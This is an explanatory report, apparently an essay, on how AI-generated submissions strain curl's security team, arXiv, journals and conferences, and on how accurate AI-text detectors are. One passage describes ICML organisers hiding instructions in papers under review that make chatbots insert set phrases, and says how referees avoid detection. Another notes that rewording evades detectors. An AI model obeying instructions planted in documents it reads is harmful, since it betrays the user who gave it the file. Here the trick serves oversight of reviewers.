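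The distinction between regular contributors and strangers affects which remedies are likely to work. Baltes and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom's research into communities that preserved shared resources through rules their members made and enforced. Regular contributors might respect such rules because they expect to come back. Strangers have less reason to respect them, so the rules have to let maintainers refuse work with little effort.

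One proposal is that a contributor who fixes a bug should include a test, which the project's computers would run on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass. The test provides useful evidence whether or not an AI wrote it, but a person still has to judge whether the fix is a good idea for the project as a whole.

Maintainers' ability to refuse contributions also hurts beginners. Many projects set aside easy tasks to help beginners start contributing. Afroz and colleagues read the archive of a mailing list for open-source mentors, where mentors complained that people using AI were quickly taking these tasks. One project stopped assigning tasks to outsiders. Another mentor said that newcomers' mistakes used to show what they had misunderstood, but AI now hides those gaps. Beginners who write a clumsy first patch by hand may therefore find fewer tasks and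 less patient reviewers, even though they haven't sent any slop.

### curl and the security reports

Maintainers can close a doubtful pull request and lose only a possible improvement, but if they ignore a genuine security report, their users stay exposed to attack. This made curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, especially vulnerable to bad reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), says in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in products from phones to cars.

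Pull requests hadn't been much of a problem for curl when Stenberg wrote about them in January 2026. Around 200 automated checks run on each one, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. Security reports are harder to test, because a person has to work out whether an attacker could do what the report describes.

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The programme had always received poor reports, but they were easy to spot.

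AI made invalid security reports look more credible. In December 2023, someone wrote in clear English to report a serious flaw in curl and suggest a fix. Stenberg read the relevant code three times in nineteen minutes, couldn't find the flaw and asked where it was. Repeated questions produced only invented answers, and he closed the report that afternoon. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that included convincing but fake output from a debugging tool and concerned a function that doesn't exist in curl.

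In earlier years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025, fewer than 5% did, so the team had to examine at least 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, compared with six or seven before.

Stenberg tried several simple remedies before ending payments for reports. He added a form that made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. He rejected an entry fee because international payments would create more work and some people with real findings wouldn't pay. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

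The curl project also moved its security reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so they returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards. Stenberg noted in his weekly email of 13 March that no security reporter had questioned the lack of rewards.

The reports to curl then got better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, and almost all showed signs of AI use. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

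The table shows what these rates imply for every 100 reports that curl received in 2024. The numbers are approximate.

| | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 225 | fewer than 11 | more than 210 |
| Spring 2026 | 450 | 70 | 380 |

### Why better reports meant more work

Reports were three times as likely to be correct in 2026 as in 2025, but there were so many more of them that the number of incorrect ones rose too. Correct reports also take longer to handle, because after confirming the flaw, the team still has to assess how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code, write a public warning and discuss it all with the reporter.

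Suppose a report that isn't a vulnerability takes one hour and a report of a real vulnerability takes eight. These times are invented, but if they are applied to the report counts in the table, the work rises from about 300 hours in 2025 to about 940 in 2026. These totals leave out the time needed to fix ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of reports in 2026.

Six people on curl's security team handle this work. They aren't paid for being on the team, though companies that buy support for curl allow Stenberg and some others to work on the project full time. Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week. In May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time and that he was worried about his teammates.

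Duplicate reports add to the load. According to Baltes and colleagues, people ran the same AI tools on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and sent its security list the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". In his October post *"ignore the slop"* (2026), Stenberg says that reports have also become longer, with every one now running to hundreds of lines and often repeating itself. But he adds that many include a working demonstration of the flaw, which saves effort.

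The pressure continued through the autumn. Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* lists 24 security fixes in the version released on 14 October. One fixed a serious flaw that an Anthropic researcher had found with the company's new service for scanning open-source code for vulnerabilities. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the almost seven years of the bounty.

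Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. The project still handles serious flaws in private. Stenberg expects the change to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report. Public reporting also gives attackers more time to use a flaw before a fix is released, so curl's users now bear some of the risk.

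*curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the results after Anthropic's service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once on 5 November. The team confirmed five, all minor, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, and none were slop in the usual sense. But no user had ever run into most of the problems, and eleven were still waiting for a fix on 18 November. Stenberg said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. In October he had expected the wider flood of reports to last for at least several more months.

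These reports make curl safer for its users. The maintainers do much of the work, while most companies that build curl into their products contribute nothing. Stenberg has asked more of these companies to pay for support so that the project can hire developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

### Did ending the bounty work?

Slop disappeared within weeks of the end of curl's bounty, but ending the bounty may not have been the cause. Curl also changed its reporting platform twice in the same period, and AI models were getting better at finding real flaws. With only one project to look at, there is no way to separate these causes.

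On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the payments might not make much difference. By the time curl announced its return to HackerOne, he wrote, reports had dropped substantially, but he wondered whether senders just hadn't found the new address. The number of reports then rose well above its old level, although curl was no longer paying for them.

Programmes such as Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, but according to HackerOne's figures, their report numbers were flat or slightly falling while curl's rose sharply in 2025. An audience member at one of Stenberg's talks said that their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase. Paying bounties was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a surge in reports.

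Better models probably explain most of the improvement in quality. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision to end its own bounty can't have caused that. Ending the payments may still have discouraged people from reporting invented flaws in the hope of a quick reward. To find out how much it helped, researchers would need to compare curl with similar projects that received as much slop in 2025 and kept paying.

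## How much extra work falls on journals, preprint servers and conferences?

Preprint servers are public archives of papers that have not necessarily been peer reviewed. The largest, arXiv, received 40,363 research papers in September 2026, or about 1,350 a day, while curl's security team struggles with a little more than one report a day. Volunteers do much of the screening at arXiv.

Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. The monthly total had doubled in eight years, and it almost doubled again by September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. If each ticket took ten minutes, they would take 1,500 hours, or a month's work for about nine full-time employees. arXiv capped submissions per person from 1 October, but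 Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for that month.

Submissions to conferences, which matter as much as journals in computer science, are rising too. AAAI, a large AI conference, received about 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, almost twice as many as the year before.

### Who handles a manuscript

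Researchers in physics and computer science often post a paper on arXiv before submitting it to a journal or conference. arXiv's moderators decide whether it is a suitable scholarly paper, but they don't check that the results are right. Journals review papers much more closely. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who form the AI task force at the management journal *Organization Science*, describe the journal's review process.

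| Step | Who does it | Paid for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation on arXiv | Moderators, with help from software and staff | Staff yes, moderators no |
| Check for plagiarism and other basic problems | Managing editor | Usually |
| First decision on whether to go further | Deputy editor, a generalist | No |
| Second decision, on whether to ask for reviews | Senior editor who knows the subject better | No |
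| Peer review | Outside referees | Rarely |
| Final decision | Editor | No |

An editor can reject a paper without outside review, which is called a desk rejection. Large conferences have to find thousands of referees at once, and many now require authors who submit papers to review other people's.

### How much of the growth comes from AI?

If submissions to arXiv had kept growing at their 2016–2024 rate of nearly 10% a year, about 24,700 papers would have arrived in September 2026. The actual number was about 15,600 higher. The blogger telescoper (2026) attributes most of arXiv's growth to AI but offers no data. Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories. This is a better clue to the cause, because new researchers alone would raise total submissions but not submissions per author.

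However, Avasthi (2026) points out that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Many researchers have presumably moved into this fashionable field, so they might have written some of the extra papers without AI's help.

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), a *Science* paper by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues that covers 2.1 million preprints. To identify AI use, they asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, recorded how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. After authors started using AI, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar authors who didn't use it. The difference was 53% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law.

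*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that the way the study dates AI adoption can make output appear to rise even if nothing has changed. The study counts authors as AI users from the first month in which the detector flags one of their abstracts. A busy month is more likely to contain a flagged abstract, so the month before the first flag, which by definition contains none, tends to be quiet. In the simplest case, where papers appear at random and the detector flags a share *p* of them, the false increase is *p*/(1 − *p*), or 17% if *p* is 14.7%. When Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the apparent increase was just as large.

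Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the distortion is real, but show that it doesn't explain the whole result. When they set random flags to the detector's rate of 14.7%, the detector's flags still gave an increase about 13% larger than the random ones did. Among authors whose abstracts the detector had flagged in 2023, output rose by 17% or 25% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, depending on how strict the definition of AI use was. A more cautious comparison gave 7%.

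These smaller figures are more believable than the original ones, but they still don't prove that AI caused the increase, because researchers who were about to write more papers may have had more reason to try AI. Even 25% more papers from AI users couldn't double arXiv's intake, but the data end in June 2024, before AI tools could do much of the literature search and analysis for a paper.

More recent figures come from *Organization Science*, where submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. ChatGPT was already available for half of the earlier period, so the full increase may be larger. Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial detector. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so those with more of it accounted for all of the growth.

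AI may not have caused all of the growth. If someone uses a chatbot to draft a paper they would have submitted anyway, the paper moves from one group to the other without adding to the total.

Pressure to publish also contributes to the rise in submissions. *Organization Science* is one of 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank business schools, and some schools pay or promote staff for publishing in them. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that had responded strongly to the ranking after it began in 2005. They matched each with a school that had a similar record beforehand but responded less. After ChatGPT came out, submissions from the responsive schools rose by about one paper every ten months more than submissions from the others, and nearly all of the difference was in papers with AI writing.

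That adds up to only five papers a month across the 48 schools, at a journal that receives more than 100, and the difference shrinks by a third when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded. Still, the difference fits Bergstrom and Gross's model, in which submissions depend on the reward for publishing relative to the effort of trying. The rewards existed long before ChatGPT, and AI reduced the effort needed to pursue them.

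### Do the extra papers deserve review?

Editors at *Organization Science* rejected most of the papers with heavy AI writing before peer review. The table covers first submissions after ChatGPT came out.

| AI writing in the abstract (Pangram score) | Papers | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
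| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

An invitation to revise is the usual step before acceptance. Excluding papers with no recorded outcome, most of which were probably still under review, editors handled about 20 papers with scores above 30% for each one they invited back, compared with about eight for the rest. The gap narrows among papers that reached referees and received a decision, where 15% of the high-scoring papers and 23% of the others got an invitation. Editors therefore do much of the sorting when they first look at a paper, which saves referees work but leaves editors with more.

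AI may not have made these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer clearly predicted rejection. People with weak papers may instead be more likely to use a chatbot to write them up.

Editors in other fields describe similar problems. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI makes articles look polished but "the underlying argument isn't quite there." The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that editors in applied linguistics and writing studies have seen submissions double or triple in a year. Some authors return a complete set of revisions the same evening they receive the request. These are editors' impressions, but they are consistent with the figures from *Organization Science*.

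### What polished prose still reveals

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether writing style still helps to identify good research. They measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of merit. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they had no detectable AI writing, but less likely if they did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern.

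On Freelancer.com, tailored proposals stopped predicting good work. In peer review, a referee who still trusts elaborate prose would do worse than one who ignores it, at least for papers written with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, just as employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on work records.

But complexity and polish are different. At *Organization Science*, editors were slightly less likely to desk-reject papers that were easier to read, so what counts as good writing may depend on the field. In both studies, AI writing tended to be harder to read. Publication is also a crude measure of merit, especially for preprints that had been out for only a few months when the data ended.

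### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent a plausible title, and authors copy it into their reference lists without looking it up. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in two large databases. They used an AI model to remove items such as web pages and to repair titles that their software had misread, then looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

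Real references can also have titles that don't appear in databases, because databases have gaps and people make typing errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of missing titles before ChatGPT and counted only any later increase above that share.

| Archive | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
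| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Almost two thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles, so the problem affects journals as well as preprint servers.

The method can't identify which references are invented, and studies that do identify them find far fewer. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked about 97 million references in biomedical articles and found 4,046 fabrications, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is one in 370. Topaz and colleagues included earlier years, when invented references were rarer, and checked only references with an identification number. That probably explains part of the gap, but its size is a good reason to treat the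 total of 146,932 as uncertain.

Smaller studies also show a rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references at one computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand to confirm 30 across several conferences and journals, or about 15 checks for each confirmed case.

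Existing checks miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers on arXiv with 30,981 that its moderators had rejected. The rejected papers had a much higher rate of invented references, but 79% of all the invented references were in papers that arXiv accepted. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. Since May 2026, arXiv has threatened to ban authors who leave such references in. But the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that staff have to judge every case and handle the appeals.

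Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a referee can't spot them by glancing down the list. The rest of the paper may be sound. The authors tend to work alone or in small teams and to have published less, which could make editors more suspicious of all newcomers, including careful ones.

Readers lose time searching for invented references that the checks miss. If one reader spent ten minutes looking for each of the 146,932 references, the searches would waste about 24,500 hours in total. Some invented titles now appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, which is making online searches less reliable. Software can look up a title with little effort, but finding out whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it still requires reading the paper.

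### Formulaic papers from public health data

NHANES is a US government survey that combines interviews with physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the data, pick one possible cause and one illness, and write a paper about the link between them. In *PLOS Biology*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 such papers published over about a decade. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

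Many of the links may be coincidences. With 100 possible causes and 100 illnesses, an author can test 10,000 pairs. Even if none were related, about 500 would pass the usual test of statistical significance, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. When Suchak and colleagues corrected 28 published links between a single factor and depression for the number of tests, only 13 remained significant.

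They didn't show that AI wrote any of these papers. The numbers had started to rise in 2022, before ChatGPT, and paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, already used templates. But AI makes it quicker to turn each pair into a readable article. A referee who sees one of these papers may find nothing obviously wrong, because the data are real and the method is standard. Only someone who knows how many similar tests people have run can see the problem clearly.

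### Too few referees, and reviews written by AI

*Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, December 2026) includes a letter from a journal that had rejected a paper on bioinformatics software without reviewing it. The journal said its "current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months and was declining more invitations to review than ever.

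This is one letter from a journal that Turner doesn't name, so we can't tell from it how common such rejections are. But it shows that an honest author lost the chance of a review because of other people's submissions. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper in *Management Science*, argues that the growth in submissions is also making journals slower and their decisions less accurate.

Overworked referees can use AI too. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each referee's habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews had no measurable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, perhaps because editors ignored them and did more of the judging themselves. If so, the referee saves time, but the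 editor has one fewer useful opinion and the author still has to answer the comments.

Pangram classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The company sells the detector it used, so it benefits from attention to the problem. The figures from *Organization Science* come from the same software. If the 21% is right and AI-written reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one.

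Some conferences now punish referees by rejecting their own papers. In March 2026 the organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, rejected 497 submissions because referees linked to them had used AI after agreeing not to. To detect this, the organisers hid instructions in the papers under review that told chatbots to include particular phrases in their reviews. This method catches referees who give the file to a chatbot and copy the answer, but misses those who remove the phrases or ask the chatbot only to write up their own notes. The rejections also punish co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the review.

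### Who benefits from easier writing

Researchers who write in a second language have the most to gain from AI. Kusumegi and colleagues originally estimated that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89% after they started using AI, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with European names in English-speaking countries. The problem with dates affects these figures too. It could exaggerate the difference between the groups, because the false increase is larger when the detector flags more of a group's papers.

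The increase in submissions to *Organization Science* did not come with better odds of acceptance. Teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and using AI did not narrow the gap. AI may still have saved these teams days of work on their English.

AI may also help researchers find a wider range of earlier work. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26% more often than those who came through Google. The Bing users also opened newer and less-cited work. But Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, even the genuine references favoured authors who were already prominent.

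Avasthi objects to treating the extra submissions as a problem in themselves. With AI tools, a researcher can sometimes get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and people still choose the questions and judge the answers. In Avasthi's view, arXiv is limiting the growth of science to what its moderators have time to read. The number of submissions can't show whether the increase is a problem, because a fast, careful researcher's papers count the same as a careless one's.

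### What the work costs, and who pays

Unpaid editors have absorbed much of the growth at *Organization Science*. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the load on each person steady or reduced it, but some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, which takes over 80 hours at an assumed 20 minutes each.

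*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that referees worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on reviews in 2020. It valued US referees' time alone at more than $1.5 billion. If each review takes as long as it did then, every 10% increase in reviews adds at least 10 million hours a year.

AAAI received roughly 14,000 more papers than the year before. If each needed two three-hour reviews, the extra work came to 84,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. Referees do some of this during hours that universities and companies pay for, which leaves less time for research and teaching, and some in the evening, unpaid.

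Publishers pay for office staff and checking software, but they have mixed incentives to screen papers. A journal that charges authors only when it accepts a paper loses money on each rejection and earns more by accepting more. A journal with low standards can therefore profit from formulaic studies, while any errors harm the researchers who later rely on those studies.

After a rejection, an author can send the same paper to another journal, where new editors and referees have to start again. Gartenberg and colleagues looked for papers that *Organization Science* had rejected and found that 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with scores below 15%. None of the high-scoring papers had appeared in a selective journal. The 1.9% represents only about eight papers, and many others were probably still under review elsewhere.

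## How accurate are automated detectors, and who pays for their mistakes?

Gartenberg and colleagues used a detector to study papers that editors had already judged in the usual way. Other organisations now use detectors to decide whose work to accept. In 2026, the chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 of 969 submissions without the usual right of appeal (NeurIPS, 2026). In 156 of those, the detector Pangram had flagged at least 80% of the paper as AI-generated.

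The best detectors are now very accurate when either a person or an AI wrote the whole text, but much less dependable when both contributed. An honest writer who gets a wrong result has few ways to disprove it.

### How detectors work

**Trained classifiers**, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, distinguish human from AI writing after training on a large collection of passages known to be one or the other. Pangram cuts a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those above 75%. Its score is the share of windows flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word. Classifiers can do badly on writing unlike their training examples, such as the output of a new model.

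**Word-probability tests** need a language model but no labelled examples. The model calculates how likely each word in a passage was, given the words before it. A text full of likely words has low "perplexity", which points to AI because chatbots tend to choose likely words. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies through the text, according to the research group Epoch AI. The open-source tool Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models. Such tests can misclassify plain or formulaic human prose as AI-generated. They also don't always work in languages other than English, where Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

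**Watermarks** are hidden statistical patterns that an AI system places in its output. In a simple version for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the chatbot favours one half. In ordinary writing, about 50% of the words come from the favoured half. Chance would produce 140 or more out of 200 less than once in ten million times, but it would produce 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time, so short texts are hard to judge.

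A watermark reader recognises only output from systems that add its watermark. The Reuters Institute explains that Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the pixels of an image, where it survives a screenshot. OpenAI has adopted SynthID for images, but Google's other competitors haven't, so the lack of a watermark is weak evidence that an image wasn't AI-generated.

**Provenance metadata** is signed information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. Some cameras and phones add it when they take a picture, and programs such as Photoshop can add it when a user saves a project. Everyone who handles the file has to preserve it, because websites can strip it out and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Accurate metadata can also mislead. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture with one of these cameras, the new file carries a valid record of being a photograph.

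### Tests on purely human and purely AI text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the share of human passages wrongly flagged as AI, and the second is the share of AI passages missed, averaged over the four models.

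| Kind of text (average length) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (80 words) | 0.5% / 0.4% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% |
| Restaurant reviews (133 words) | 0.8% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% |
| Blog posts (199 words) | 0% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 2.4% | 0% / 0.7% |
| News articles (460 words) | 0.1% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Résumés (790 words) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
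| Novel excerpts (967 words) | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

Errors are more common in short texts. For restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% and GPTZero 3.3%.

These figures make all three tools look more accurate than they would be in practice. A detector gives each passage a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as AI. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas picked the thresholds that worked best on the same passages they were testing, which a magazine or school can't do. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of passages by Claude Opus 4. Pangram still did well, flagging no human passages and missing 1% to 3% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

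Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including one in ten of the fiction passages. Each tool missed at most 2 of 297 passages that an AI wrote from a short prompt, but all of them did worse when the AI imitated a particular author.

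A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or one in 165. In a much larger sample from Visokay and colleagues, a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages, while an open model flagged 1,593, or 8%. Pangram 4's result matches the company's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Pangram also claims a rate of 1 in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

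Some tools are far less accurate than others. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram, Originality.ai and Grammarly rated them human or nearly so. ZeroGPT rated an obituary of Joan Didion 66% AI, and Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% AI. A reader who checks a suspicious story with the first tool they find could easily get a worthless result.

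A paper described by the University of Florida (2026) calls even commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", partly because they aren't robust.

Pangram claims 99.8% accuracy for a preview version of its image detector, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. Like Deezer's error rate for music, this figure comes from the company itself. Even at that accuracy, the detector would make 2,000 mistakes per million images. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, warns that noise or lower quality can mislead image and voice detectors. People often lower the quality of files innocently, for example by compressing them before reposting them.

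### When a person and an AI share the writing

Detectors have more trouble with text that a person wrote and an AI edited. Before they rejected anyone, the NeurIPS chairs tried to measure this by having GPT-5.5 alter 100-word extracts from ten pre-ChatGPT papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the extracts that GPT-5.5 had only proofread or copy-edited, and none in which it had written at most the last 20%.

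*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Pangram flagged none of a set of abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI lightly edited them, it flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. This test and the NeurIPS test used different texts and probably different editing instructions, and ten extracts are too few to settle the question. I would not rely on the NeurIPS test to show that copy-editing is safe.

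A flag on an AI-edited abstract isn't strictly a false positive, because an AI did change the text. It becomes a mistake if the rules allow such editing, or if someone takes it to mean that an AI wrote the paper. Some detectors rarely flag AI-edited text. On one set of AI-edited passages in *SnapJudge* (2026), detection rates ranged from 0.9% for Binoculars to 59% for a classifier called EditLens.

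Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and half human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 human, but disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of the other 500. For each of these 118 articles, at least one of the tools was wrong.

The same detector can also give different results for the same text. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* quotes James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal*, who rescanned three opinion pieces that the newspaper study had flagged as containing AI text. Pangram now rated one of them 100% human and another 44% AI. The study had used an older version of Pangram, which may explain the difference, but an accusation based on the old result would still be on record.

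A detector's rating can also depend on how much text it is given. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram rated a section of about 300 words from his essay as 100% AI. When deBoer entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human. Cutting the section into smaller pieces also changed its rating to human.

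An accuser who tests an essay section by section has many chances to get a false positive. College applicants face a similar problem because they submit several essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked essays from before ChatGPT and found that Pangram and GPTZero seldom labelled one "AI". False positives were much more common when "mixed" labels also counted, and they affected a larger share of applicants than of essays. For example, if a detector flagged 0.5% of honest essays, it would flag at least one essay from about 2% of honest applicants who submitted four.

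### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

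The likely cause was low perplexity, which means predictable wording. People with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and so do chatbots. When the researchers had ChatGPT replace the words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might use, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so a student could use AI to make an essay less likely to be flagged.

The detector company Turnitin responded that it had found significantly more false positives for non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports Turnitin's response, also mentions anecdotes about autistic writers facing similar suspicion.

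Later evidence shows that the rate of false flags depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four simpler word-probability tests flagged nearly all of them.

Professional editing by a native speaker lowered the false-positive rate of the classifier MAGE from 17% to 8%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. Authors can't choose which detector a journal uses, so paying for an editor might increase their risk of being wrongly flagged.

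These results don't prove the kind of bias the 2023 study reported, because Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native authors, whom the tools may have flagged just as often. They also tested no commercial detectors, and neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reports separate results for second-language writers. Pangram's low error rates make a bias as large as the one in 2023 unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. Error rates also vary between languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic.

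### What a flag is worth

To estimate how likely it is that a flagged author used AI, an editor needs to know both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of incoming material that is AI-made. The same is true for viewers judging video clips.

Suppose a magazine receives 10,000 submissions, 10% of them AI-made, and its detector catches 90% of the AI submissions and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 AI submissions and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% of submissions are AI-made, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of the submissions it flags are from honest authors. The table shows two more cases.

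| Share of submissions AI-made | Human items wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
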